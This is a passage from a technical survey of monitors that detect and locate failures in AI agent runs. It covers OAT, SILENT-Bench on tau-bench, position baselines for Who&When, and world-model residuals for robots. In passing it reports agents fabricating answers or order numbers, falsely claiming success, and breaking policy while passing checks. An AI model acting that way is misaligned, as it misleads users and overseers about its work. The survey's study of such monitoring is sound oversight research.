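The symbol ⊙ means component-by-component multiplication, so a gate value near 0 blocks that component. The gate trains only on successful MCP-Atlas runs, and the loss does not directly train it to block unfamiliar signals. It still raised OAT's AUROC on Who&When from 0.586, about the same as a prompted GPT-5, to 0.758. On MCP-Atlas, the gate lowered performance by 0.028.

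### Why OAT needs a finished run

OAT is fast, but it can't score a run in progress because t/T requires the final number of steps. Yeh and colleagues nonetheless say that it makes real-time failure attribution practical. The curve X is also a problem for live use because it is a natural cubic spline. Morrill, Yang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Online Prediction Tasks* that each new data point changes such a spline everywhere, including at earlier times. They propose other curves that do not depend on later data. A live version of OAT could use one of these, but it would also have to replace t/T, perhaps with a step count.

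### Conformal thresholds

OAT can return the three steps with the highest scores, but it then returns three regardless of how many are faulty. It can instead use a threshold from conformal prediction. Suppose a builder has scores for 99 normal examples and gets one new normal example. If all 100 are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. If the threshold is the 80th smallest of the 99 scores, the new example therefore has a 20% chance of causing a false alarm, whatever the distribution of the scores. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses this reasoning to test whether new, independent samples match a reference set.

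OAT holds back a fifth of the successful runs, pools the scores of all their steps and sets the threshold at the 80% quantile. Yeh and colleagues say that this guarantees a false positive rate of 20% on steps like those in the training data. But steps from the same run are not exchangeable with steps from other runs, since one odd request can raise many scores at once. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) describes the same problem with pupils sampled from a few classrooms. The roughly 150 steps used to set OAT's threshold come from only about 21 runs, so they provide far less evidence than 150 independent steps would. Yeh and colleagues also used the held-back runs to decide when to stop training, although the guarantee requires runs that played no part in fitting the model.

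Lee and colleagues solve this by giving every group the same total weight, so a 19-step run would count no more than a 3-step run. Their proof also requires the members of a group to be exchangeable, but the steps of a run have an order. With this weighting, the guarantee could cover a step picked at random from a new successful run, but not first steps or last steps in particular.

The guarantee is weaker still for failed runs, the only ones OAT is meant for. After a mistake, even a sensible step follows a history that may not occur in any successful run, so its score may be higher. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that conformal assumptions are hard to maintain for agents, because earlier decisions change the distribution of later states. According to *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), mild violations of these assumptions cause only small errors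 in coverage, but a failed run may violate them more severely.

The threshold can also be too high. An agent may make a mistake, correct it and still succeed, which puts a faulty step among the normal ones. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that such contamination often makes a detector too cautious, so it misses more real outliers.

Even if the guarantee held, a false-alarm rate of 20% per step would be far too high for monitoring live runs. If steps were independent, 79% of successful seven-step runs would contain at least one flagged step.

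Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*, avoid the problem of dependent steps by treating each failed run as a single example. They calibrate on runs with a labelled decisive error and return an unbroken stretch of steps that contains the error with a chosen probability. The labels let them limit how often they miss the error, which they could not do with successful runs alone. But on Who&When, with the probability set to 80%, their best method ruled out only 31% of the steps, so a person would still have to read most of a typical run.

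### Accuracy on MCP-Atlas and Who&When

Yeh and colleagues compared OAT with GPT-4o and GPT-5, which received the whole log in one prompt and named the likely errors. On MCP-Atlas, they also tested two older outlier detectors that score each step separately.

| Method | MCP-Atlas F1 | MCP-Atlas AUROC | Who&When F1 | Who&When AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random step | 0.255 | 0.529 | 0.137 | 0.547 |
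| GPT-4o | 0.212 | 0.509 | 0.151 | 0.566 |
| GPT-5 | 0.181 | 0.515 | 0.152 | 0.584 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.411 | 0.569 | not tested | not tested |
| Isolation forest | 0.411 | 0.589 | not tested | not tested |
| OAT, three highest scores | 0.420 | 0.629 | 0.225 | 0.758 |
| OAT, conformal threshold | 0.435 | 0.629 | 0.211 | 0.758 |

The paper's headline gains of 20% on MCP-Atlas and 7% on Who&When are percentage-point differences in F1 between OAT and the prompted models. Those models are weak baselines, since both did worse on MCP-Atlas than picking one step at random. About one step in five is faulty in the failed MCP-Atlas runs, so flagging every step would give an F1 of roughly 0.35, well above either model's score.

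The older detectors are a better comparison, and OAT beats them by only 0.024 in F1 and 0.04 in AUROC. Most of its performance on MCP-Atlas therefore seems to come from learning what normal activations look like, and little from modelling a path.

On Who&When, OAT's three highest-scoring steps included the decisive error in 45% of runs. Three different random guesses would include it in up to about 41% of runs, since one guess was right 13.7% of the time. OAT's AUROC of 0.758 is more impressive, but ranking the steps from first to last would give roughly 0.6 to 0.7, because errors tend to come early.

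The Who&When runs came from GPT-4o, whose activations are not public, so the team ran the logs through Qwen3.5-27B instead. They then used correlation alignment (CORAL), which transforms the Who&When vectors so that their covariance matches that of the MCP-Atlas vectors. CORAL needs no labels, but they fitted it on the same runs they tested. When they fitted it on four fifths of the runs and tested on the rest, every measure fell, though OAT remained competitive with GPT-5. An operator would therefore need a batch of runs from a new system before OAT could transfer to it.

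### How much faster it is

OAT took 7 milliseconds per run on MCP-Atlas and 16 on Who&When. GPT-4o took over 4 seconds and GPT-5 nearly 40, so OAT is reported to be 200 to 5,000 times faster. OAT's timings exclude the time needed to compute the activations. This is reasonable if the operator runs the agent's own model and saves its activations during the run, but not for agents built on a closed model such as GPT-4o. When this time is included, OAT takes about one second on two H200 GPUs and is 4 to 35 times faster than the prompted models.

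### Which settings matter

Yeh and colleagues took activations from nine depths of the 64-layer model, and the later layers worked best. Averaging activations over all the tokens in a step clearly beat using only the last token, perhaps because an error often appears in the middle of the agent's reasoning or in the arguments of a tool call. Activations from three other open-weight models worked almost as well as Qwen's. More training runs also helped, and above 50 runs it mattered little which ones they picked.

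The OAT paper uses the labelled MCP-Atlas failures to measure the effects of layer and averaging. If these results guided the final design, labelled failures influenced OAT's settings, even though neither the training nor the conformal threshold used any.

### Errors and their consequences

The researchers also examined six runs in detail. In one, an agent had to find charging stations near the oldest hospital in the United States. Its search for the hospital failed, so it made up an answer and looked for stations near the wrong place. OAT gave its highest score to the invented answer and lower scores to the steps that relied on it. In another run, the agent overlooked the right tool at the first step, and OAT missed this mistake. Its scores climbed from step 4 to step 10, while the agent followed a poor search plan, and were also high at step 11, where the agent wrote that it could not reach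 the file.

On Who&When, the earliest step that OAT flagged came before the decisive error in 68% of runs and after it in 32%. Yeh and colleagues conclude that OAT finds the start of an error twice as often as its later symptoms. The two shares add up to 100%, so the 68% must include runs where OAT flagged the exact step of the error. But it also includes runs where the earliest flag was a false alarm on a sound step before the error, so it does not show how often OAT found the error.

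Two later papers measured how often OAT's top-scoring step was the decisive error. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 9.7% on the generated half of Who&When and 5.2% on the hand-crafted half, compared with 16.4% and 5.8% for random guessing. OAT clearly beat guessing on two of that paper's six test sets. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues) reports 16.7% and 10.1% with the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Both teams were promoting rival methods, but both found that OAT rarely puts the decisive error first on Who&When. The language-model search in *FALAT* (2026) reaches 46.0% and 29.1%.

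The activations may be part of the reason. Jin and colleagues compared decisive errors with the steps just before them, using averaged last-layer activations from Qwen3.5-27B, the kind OAT starts from. The average cosine similarity was 0.90 on the generated runs and 0.77 on the hand-crafted ones, so the activations for a decisive error are often similar to those for the step before it.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues point to another cause, which they call downstream contamination. In one Who&When run, a wrong click at step 12 opens an irrelevant page, and the agent spends the next steps trying to recover. These attempts can look stranger than the click, so a detector that scores each step separately tends to pick too late a step. Their method, SOAP, uses the language model's attention weights to estimate which earlier steps each later step relied on, and passes part of the later step's score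 back to them. It reached 47.6% on the generated runs and 34.5% on the hand-crafted ones. SOAP learns from failed runs without step labels, but the team used labelled errors from a fifth of each benchmark to choose its settings.

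## SILENT-Bench, which measures distance in the agent's internal activations

OAT models how an agent's activations change over a run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) presents a simpler detector, which measures how far each activation lies from the average over successful runs, and a test set for it, SILENT-Bench. Rules that ignore what happens in a run, such as counting its steps or always attributing the failure to the last one, did surprisingly well on the same tests.

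### Customer-service tasks with a checkable outcome

SILENT-Bench uses tasks from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service benchmark with 50 tasks for an airline and 115 for an online shop. The agent talks with a customer, played by another language model, and uses tools to look up or change records while following a written policy. In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper ones. If the agent can't do both, she wants whichever saves her more money, and the correct result is the return alone.

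Each task has one correct final database state, so a program can check whether a run succeeded by comparing its final database with the correct one, regardless of how the conversation went.

The main test set contains 660 runs by Llama 3.1 8B, four attempts at each of the 165 tasks, with the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B playing the customer. Only 64 runs succeeded. In a typical failure, the agent looks up the customer's details and then politely hands the conversation to a human without making the requested change.

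Naagarajan and Streif replay a failed run to find where it went wrong. They apply the known correct actions to a fresh copy of the database to get the target state. They then stop the failed run at each point and test whether the correct actions can still reach the target from there. The decisive step is the first one after which the correct actions can no longer reach it. For example, an agent that cancels an order it should have modified may have made the target unreachable.

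Only 66 of the 596 failures (11%) contain a decisive action. The share is 36% for the airline and 2% for the shop. In the other failures, the agent stopped while the goal was still reachable, so no action was decisive. By convention, the label for these runs marks the point where the agent gave up, which is either the hand-off to a human or its last tool call.

### How the detector scores a run

At each step t, the detector takes the activation hₜ from the model's last layer, just before the agent starts to write. For Llama 3.1 8B this vector has d = 4,096 numbers. The detector computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each number over the steps of the trusted runs, which are the successful ones. The score of a step is

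zₜ = ‖(hₜ − μ)/σ‖ / √d

This is the Mahalanobis distance with correlations ignored, divided by √d so that scores are comparable across models of different sizes. A step that lies one standard deviation from the mean in every coordinate scores 1. If 1% of its coordinates move to ten standard deviations and the rest stay at one, the score rises only to 1.41. The score therefore responds mainly to deviations spread over many coordinates. That seems to suit the data, because Naagarajan and Streif searched for single features that were active in failing runs and quiet in successful ones, and found almost none.

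A run's score is its largest zₜ. SILENT-Bench fixed this rule in advance, and it was the best or tied for best on only 3 of 13 datasets. The rule also tends to raise the scores of long runs, which have more chances to produce one high value.

The detector can add two other signals. One is whether any tool call returned an error. The other is text distance, the cosine distance between the agent's messages and the average over trusted runs, using the same small embedding model as LumiMAS and MASC. The combined score is

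D = Σₛ (s − s̄) / σ̂ₛ

where s̄ and σ̂ₛ are the mean and standard deviation of signal s over the trusted runs. If the activation distance is two standard deviations above its mean, the text distance one above and the error signal half a standard deviation below, D is 2.5. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds the 90% quantile of the trusted scores, so it should flag about 10% of good runs.

All three signals have equal weight, because tuning the weights would require labelled failures. On an earlier set of 165 runs, equal weights did almost as well as tuned ones, with an AUROC of 0.859 compared with 0.862. Both figures are too high, because the trusted runs were compared with a reference that included them. When each trusted run was left out of its own reference, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.813.

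Scoring takes about a third of a millisecond per run if the operator has saved the agent's activations.

### Which runs count as normal

Naagarajan and Streif call the detector label-free, but it relies on the benchmark's grader to identify successes. A company without a known correct database state would have to infer success from later events, such as whether the customer complained.

Even if the databases are compared perfectly, an agent can pass some τ-bench tasks by doing nothing, because the request is one it should refuse and the correct database is the unchanged one. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. The agent in SILENT-Bench passed fewer, at 23% and 4%. Many of the 64 trusted runs may therefore be cases where the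 agent gave up on a task that happened to require no changes. The detector would then learn normal behaviour partly from runs that look like the failures, and whether a run succeeded would depend more on the task than on what the agent did.

The scoring of trusted runs adds to this problem. It leaves each run out of its own reference but keeps the other attempts at the same task, so a success may look more normal than it would on a new task. Leaving out all four attempts would be a stricter test.

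A run can also reach the right state while breaking the rules. Yao and colleagues mention an agent that issues a return without asking the customer to confirm it. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) used GPT-5 to check successful τ-bench runs by three stronger agents for such violations. GPT-5 found violations in 27% to 78% of the successful runs, depending on the agent. Manual checks of 131 flagged airline runs confirmed about 94% of them.

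The activation reference tolerates some outright failures. When Naagarajan and Streif mixed failed runs into the trusted set until they made up 30% of it, the AUROC of activation distance stayed at about 0.84, while that of text distance fell from 0.857 to 0.753. They suggest that most steps of a failed run are normal, so the run barely moves an average taken over steps. The text reference instead uses one vector per run, which includes the wording of the hand-off.

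### Detection results

The table shows AUROC on the 660 runs. Cycle detection flags repeated actions, and graph rarity flags tool sequences that never occur in trusted runs. Both reimplement earlier detectors.

| Score | All runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation distance | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Step count | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Cycle detection | 0.670 | not reported | not reported |
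| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Graph rarity | 0.619 | not reported | not reported |
| Text distance | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Language-model judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

The figures for all runs are easy to misread because the agent failed 96% of the retail runs and 77% of the airline runs. A rule that flagged every retail run would have an AUROC of 0.73 on the combined set, higher than everything in the table except activation distance.

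Within the airline domain, activation distance is barely better than counting steps (0.783 against 0.769). Within the retail domain, it is far better (0.794 against 0.585), but there were only 18 successful retail runs to compare with.

Naagarajan and Streif also removed the part of each score that transcript length predicts, which lowered the AUROC of activation distance from 0.787 to 0.679. They did not adjust for the number of steps, although it was the stronger predictor. Doing so could lower the AUROC further.

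The most demanding test excludes failures in which a tool returned an error. On the 73 remaining failures and 62 successes, activation distance scored 0.624, with a 95% interval from 0.523 to 0.720. Text distance scored 0.582, and its interval included 0.5. Activation distance therefore helps only a little in detecting failures that have no visible symptom.

Text distance and activation distance catch somewhat different failures. In one retail run, the agent tried to exchange an item using an invented order number. The call looked like any other exchange request, so text distance missed it, but the activations were far from normal. Text distance is better at catching runs in which the agent immediately hands over to a human, because the wording is distinctive and a single step gives the activation detector little to measure.

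The judge was Mistral-Small-24B, which received the whole conversation and one fixed prompt. It labelled 99% of the runs failures, so its verdicts were almost useless for ranking. The 0.433 in the table uses the probability it gave to that verdict, and is still no better than guessing. The judge could not inspect the database, and a successful run can end in the same hand-off as a failed one.

A test of one weak judge with one prompt is limited evidence, but a larger study had similar results. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested five judges with five prompts on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, even with the full task specification. A simple classifier based on word frequencies, trained on labelled failures, reached 0.83 on new tasks. Transcripts therefore contain useful clues that distance from an average text may miss. The two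 studies aren't directly comparable, because Advani looked only at failures where the agent claimed to have succeeded. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also older than the best current models.

### How the simulated customer changes the results

On the earlier set of 165 runs, GPT-4o played the customer and text distance had an AUROC of 0.805. With Qwen2.5-32B as the customer and the same method of generating the agent's text, text distance's AUROC fell to 0.547, while activation distance's rose from 0.781 to 0.810. Text distance uses only the agent's messages, so the customer model must have affected it through the agent's replies or through which runs succeeded.

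Naagarajan and Streif conclude that how well a text monitor works depends partly on which model writes the other half of the conversation. The two scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear. On the airline runs alone, text distance still scored 0.745 with Qwen as the customer. The drop must therefore come mostly from the retail runs or from mixing the two domains, and only four retail runs with that customer succeeded. The larger set of 660 runs, also with Qwen, does have a similarly low overall score (0.551), though.

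The customer model also affects whether the agent succeeds. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the retail agent and changed only the simulated customer, and the success rate ranged from 67% to 76%. They also had people play the customer on 18 of the tasks, and found that simulated customers were more polite and asked more questions than the people did. An operator who builds the reference from simulated conversations may therefore have to rebuild it once real customers arrive. None of these studies tested a monitor on conversations with real people.

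### Why naming the last step works so well

The detector can also identify the step where a run went wrong by picking the one with the largest zₜ. The table compares its accuracy with that of two rules that ignore the content, for the earlier runs with GPT-4o as the customer.

| Agent and domain | Random step | Always the last step | Largest activation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, airline | 50% | 88% | 53% |
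| Llama 8B, retail | 31% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 70B, airline | 14% | 67% | 31% |

Always naming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time. The activation detector is right far less often, and on the retail runs it does worse than random guessing. Random guessing does so well on the 8B airline runs because 14 of the 34 failures have only one step.

Guessing the last step works best because most of these failures have no decisive action, so the label marks the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the end. On 38 failures where replay confirmed a decisive step, the best position rule was right 44% of the time, compared with 43% for random guessing.

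Judges also lose accuracy because they define the decisive step differently from the labels. When asked for the decisive step, Mistral-Small-24B usually chose an early mistake and matched the label in 41% of the 8B airline failures. Once the prompt explained that the label marks the point where the agent gives up, it matched 85%, still slightly below the last-step rule.

The share of failures with a decisive step varies widely. With GPT-4.1 as the agent on τ²-bench, replay confirmed a decisive step in 63% of retail failures and 87% of telecom failures. For a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs with tests, the share was 8%.

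Replay tests whether the agent can still succeed, but doesn't measure how likely it is to do so. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured this likelihood by restarting coding agents from points along their failed runs. Four language-model judges had labelled steps as the first mistake, but for 66% of these labels, the agent's chance of success did not drop at the labelled step. Step labels can therefore be doubtful even when they don't simply mark the end of a run.

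### Correcting published results for position

Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting how much a method improves on the best rule that uses only position:

L = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best position rule

Each candidate rule always names the same step, either the first, the middle or the last. The best rule is chosen on a random half of the runs and measured on the other half, so that it isn't tested on the runs used to choose it, and the results are averaged over many such splits. The calculation needs only the labelled positions, so it works for any benchmark that publishes them.

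They applied the idea to ten published results on Who&When. One of the methods is *AgenTracer* (2025), which trained a model on failures produced by planting faults in runs or replaying runs with changes. RAFFLES, CORRECT and CHIEF are other methods for locating errors. The best position rule is to choose the first step on the generated runs (15.9% correct) and the last step on the hand-crafted ones (12.1%).

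| Method | Runs | Step accuracy | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | generated | 51.6% | 35.7 | 25 to 46 |
| AgenTracer, with the answer | generated | 42.9% | 27.0 | 16 to 37 |
| CORRECT | generated | 38.1% | 22.2 | 12 to 33 |
| AgenTracer, without the answer | generated | 37.3% | 21.4 | 11 to 32 |
| Zhang and colleagues, best result | generated | 25.4% | 9.5 | −1 to 19 |
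| CHIEF | hand-crafted | 29.3% | 17.2 | 2 to 31 |
| RAFFLES | hand-crafted | 27.6% | 15.5 | 2 to 29 |
| AgenTracer | hand-crafted | 20.7% | 8.6 | −5 to 21 |
| CORRECT | hand-crafted | 17.2% | 5.1 | −7 to 17 |
| Zhang and colleagues, best result | hand-crafted | 8.6% | −3.4 | −14 to 7 |

Six of the ten results keep a clear advantage. RAFFLES keeps one on both halves, while AgenTracer and CORRECT keep one only on the generated runs.

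The size of the gain depends on which position rules are allowed. On the generated runs, always naming the second step is right 26.0% of the time, compared with 15.9% for the first step. The second-step rule also does slightly better than the best result in the original Who&When paper, though RAFFLES, AgenTracer and CORRECT score far higher.

The anomaly detectors covered earlier also compare poorly with position rules. On the generated runs, MASC's accuracy of 21.72% is below that of the second-step rule. On the hand-crafted runs, MASC beats the last-step rule by nearly nine points, which is about the same as AgenTracer's gain, and the interval for AgenTracer's gain includes zero. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues found OAT no more accurate than position rules, while their own method, SOAP, is far more accurate. So is the more recent *DeFA* (2026), which links each step to its sources and later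 effects and reaches 52.7% on Who&When.

Larger benchmarks still have this problem. *DeFA* reaches 80.3% on the text portion of Who&When Pro, but *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that the labelled error was the final step in 1,707 of 3,276 runs from one agent system in that collection. Always naming the last step would therefore be right on 52% of those runs.

To check that their correction for position doesn't reject every method, Naagarajan and Streif also tested it on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution and position helps very little. Two language-model judges beat the best position rule by 9 to 33 points on the four parts of the benchmark, and six of those eight results survived a correction for multiple testing. None of the methods they ran themselves on agent runs survived that correction.

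### Precision when failures are rare

On the earlier set of 165 runs, the combined detector had a precision of 0.978 and a recall of 0.632 at a nominal false positive rate of 10%. Failures made up 87% of those runs, so even alarms raised at random would have been right about 87% of the time. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision would be 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and 0.06 if 1% failed. At a 1% failure rate, 1,000 runs would produce about six correct alarms and 99 false ones.

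A stricter threshold, with a false positive rate of 5%, lowers recall to 0.576 but raises precision to 0.38 when 5% of runs fail and to 0.10 when 1% do. These thresholds came from only 21 trusted runs, so the actual false positive rates could be quite different. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the detector to decide which runs people should review first, and choosing the threshold by how many alarms the reviewers can handle.

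### Other tasks and models

Few of the open models that SILENT-Bench tried could complete enough τ-bench tasks to provide a reference. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, succeeded in 3 of 50 airline runs. SILENT-Bench therefore tested other models mainly on school mathematics problems from GSM8K and questions about financial reports from FinQA. The agents had a calculator, and a wrong answer counted as a silent failure. The table shows AUROC.

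| Task and agent | Successes / runs | Length | Text distance | Activation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 8B | 29 / 100 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| GSM8K, Qwen 7B | 852 / 1,319 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K, Mistral 24B | 233 / 300 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| GSM8K, Qwen 32B | 256 / 300 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| FinQA, Llama 8B | 58 / 191 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| FinQA, Qwen 7B | 74 / 191 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
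| FinQA, Mistral 24B | 97 / 191 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

Activation distance beats text distance in six of the seven cases but transcript length in only four. The clearest result is for Qwen 7B on GSM8K, where the reference contains 852 successful runs and neither length nor text distance does much better than guessing.

Mistral-Small-24B did succeed often enough on τ-bench, in 20 of 50 airline runs. On the airline runs, activation distance scored 0.64 and text distance 0.71, but the intervals are so wide that the order could easily be reversed. The strong τ-bench results for activations therefore come only from Llama models.

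More capable agents also tend to fail differently. In Advani's collection of τ²-bench runs by eight newer models, 82% of runs succeeded, and in nearly half of the airline and retail failures the agent claimed to have completed the task. In SILENT-Bench, most failures end with the agent giving up. The arithmetic test comes closest to testing detection of confident wrong results, and activation distance was usually less accurate there than on the main τ-bench set.

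## Robots and reinforcement-learning agents, where the next state can be predicted

A language agent can continue a run in many acceptable ways. A robot's next state is much easier to predict. If an arm in a known position receives a command to move two centimetres to the left, physics leaves little doubt about where it will be a moment later. A dynamics model learns such regularities from recorded runs. It takes the current state sₜ and the action aₜ and predicts the next state, which gives the residual

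eₜ = ‖sₜ₊₁ − f(sₜ, aₜ)‖²

A dynamics model takes the agent's action as an input and predicts only what follows from it, so a large residual suggests that the environment responded differently than it did in training. MASC instead predicts what the agent will do, so an unusual but sensible action raises its anomaly score.

### Three causes of a large residual

A large prediction error may come from an unfamiliar environment, such as a slippery floor that the training runs did not include. It may also come from a faulty policy (the network that chooses the robot's actions), because bad actions can carry the robot into states that normal runs never reach. Or it may come from harmless randomness, which makes some outcomes unpredictable even when everything works.

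Randomness was an early problem in research on curious agents. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) describes an agent that earns rewards for its own prediction errors. A television showing white noise would hold its attention, because the agent can never learn to predict the next image. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) uses the standard distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness and remains however much data the model has.

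An ensemble tries to separate them. The builder trains M models on different random samples of the same normal runs and measures how much their predictions differ:

d = (1/M) Σₘ ‖ŝ⁽ᵐ⁾ − s̄‖²

Here ŝ⁽ᵐ⁾ is the prediction of model m and s̄ is the average prediction. Suppose the next state is a coin flip, recorded as 0 or 1. After many flips, every model predicts 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 for either outcome, but the disagreement is zero. In an unfamiliar state, three models might predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The squared error of their average is still 0.25, but the disagreement is 0.107. In a test with images of handwritten digits, *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) found that disagreement fell almost to zero on random transitions once the models had enough examples, while prediction error stayed high.

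However, disagreement between the models misses some anomalies because it is calculated without the observed next state. If a motor jams in a familiar position, the models all predict the same movement, so disagreement stays low even though the movement never happens.

| Event | Prediction error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar state | usually high | usually high |
| Jammed motor in a familiar state | high | low |
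| Random outcome in a familiar state | high | low |
| Bad action with predictable results | low | low |

Even together, the two scores can't distinguish a fault, such as a jammed motor, from normal randomness, such as a coin flip. Telling them apart requires a model of which outcomes are possible and how probable each one is. Neither score detects a bad action with predictable results, such as a robot placing a cup on the wrong shelf.

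### OOD-RL-Bench, which compares the scores on the same faults

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with four possible engine actions. The spacecraft's state is described by eight numbers, including position, speed and tilt. They trained one policy by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, and fitted every detector to 30 normal runs of that policy. They then tested nine kinds of fault, introducing each kind a third of the way through 20 runs of up to 500 steps.

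The detector PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model) addresses the coin-flip problem by sampling several possible next states from the probability distribution that each model in its ensemble predicts. The score is the squared distance from the observed state to the closest sample, so an outcome that the models predict as possible scores low even if it isn't the average one.

The benchmark compares each score after the fault with the score at the same step of a fault-free run started from the same random seed, because some scores rise during any run. When Mittag and colleagues labelled the later part of fault-free runs as abnormal, a detector based on how quickly nearby paths diverge still reached an AUROC of 0.812. With the matched comparison, it averaged only 0.539 on real faults.

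| Fault | Best detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | time-series features | 0.999 |
| Sensor readings that drop to zero | time-series features | 0.998 |
| Readings shuffled over time | time-series features | 0.999 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | density estimate | 0.997 |
| Delayed readings | PEDM | 0.697 |
| Engine command that sticks | density estimate | 0.919 |
| Movements scaled up | PEDM | 0.927 |
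| Movements scaled up for one engine only | PEDM | 0.636 |
| Scaling that grows gradually | PEDM | 0.869 |

The time-series detector summarises recent readings with statistics such as their average and spread. The density estimate measures how rare a state is among normal ones. It beat PEDM on the sticking engine, apparently because the spacecraft soon drifted into unusual positions, which were easier to detect than the fault itself. Autoencoder error, ensemble disagreement and Mahalanobis distance did not come first on any fault.

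PEDM's ranking was good, but its alarms were slow. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data, and its first alarm came an average of 272 steps after the fault, out of the 334 steps remaining. It never raised an alarm for the fault limited to one engine. The time-series detector took 49 steps on average.

That test covered only one spacecraft and one policy. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) extended it to six environments, including simulated walking robots and the video game Breakout, with ten policies in each. The table gives average AUROC in both studies.

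| Score | LunarLander, nine faults | Six environments, four faults |
|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 0.917 |
| Prediction error of one model | not tested | 0.911 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 0.898 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 0.864 |
| Autoencoder error | 0.705 | 0.861 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 0.827 |
| Density estimate | 0.730 | 0.715 |

Most scores are higher in the second column, probably in part because the faults are easier. The main comparison kept only faults whose strength the researchers could vary reliably in every environment, which excluded delayed readings and the one-engine fault. The ranking still shows that checking predictions against what happened worked better than measuring the models' uncertainty, since a single dynamics model did almost as well as PEDM and both beat disagreement.

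The follow-up also introduced a detector that compares a forward model with one that predicts the previous state from the next. It had the highest AUROC, 0.958, but the forward model alone did about as well with the same calibration and smoothing. Mittag and colleagues therefore recommend the simpler version.

### Error, uncertainty or probability

Two studies of real and simulated robot arms calculated several scores from the same world model, a dynamics model that predicts compressed camera images. In Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, the tasks included picking up a needle and pulling back artificial tissue. The test set had 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. With images from a camera on the robot's wrist, the results were:

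| Score | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Improbability of the observed outcome | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| Prediction error | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| Predictive uncertainty | 4.1% | 0.0% |

Huang and colleagues point out that prediction error measures the distance from a single predicted outcome, so it can penalise harmless variation, while uncertainty doesn't account for what actually happened. When they set each threshold afterwards to allow 5% false alarms per task, prediction error caught only 29.1% of failures and probability caught 96.9%, so thresholds can't explain the gap. The camera mattered almost as much as the score, since the probability score caught only 46.2% of failures with a fixed camera.

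In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) detected failures in a two-armed robot handling data-centre cables with 92.0% accuracy using uncertainty, 87.9% using prediction error and 61.0% using autoencoder error. They suggest that prediction error can miss a failure when a prediction happens to match an abnormal outcome. The test set had only seven normal and nine failed runs, too few to establish that uncertainty is better than prediction error.

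The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes several other systems that compare predicted and observed transitions while a robot works. One of them, Foresight, uses failure data, since it learns from labels that mark each finished run as a success or a failure.

### FAIL-Detect and its candidate scores

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced FAIL-Detect, which monitors robots that learn by imitating human demonstrations. At each decision, the robot's policy receives an observation Oₜ, made up of camera features and the robot's own position, and generates a short sequence of actions Aₜ. FAIL-Detect measures how far the observation, the planned actions or both depart from successful demonstrations, without predicting the next state.

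| Score | Input | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| logpZO | observation | a poor match to the noise that familiar observations produce |
| lopO | observation | low estimated probability density |
| NatPN | observation | uncertainty about which group the observation belongs to |
| DER | both | uncertainty about which actions should follow |
| RND | both | failure to imitate a fixed random network |
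| CFM | observation | a curved path from observation to noise |
| SPARC | actions | jerky movement |
| STAC | actions | successive plans that conflict |
| PCA-kmeans | observation | distance from the nearest of 64 cluster centres |

Random network distillation (RND) uses a network with fixed random weights. A second network learns to copy its outputs on successful runs, and the anomaly score is the squared difference between the two networks' outputs. The score is usually higher on unfamiliar inputs, which the second network copies poorly. The first network always gives the same output for the same input, so random events in the world can't make its output unpredictable, which avoids the television problem.

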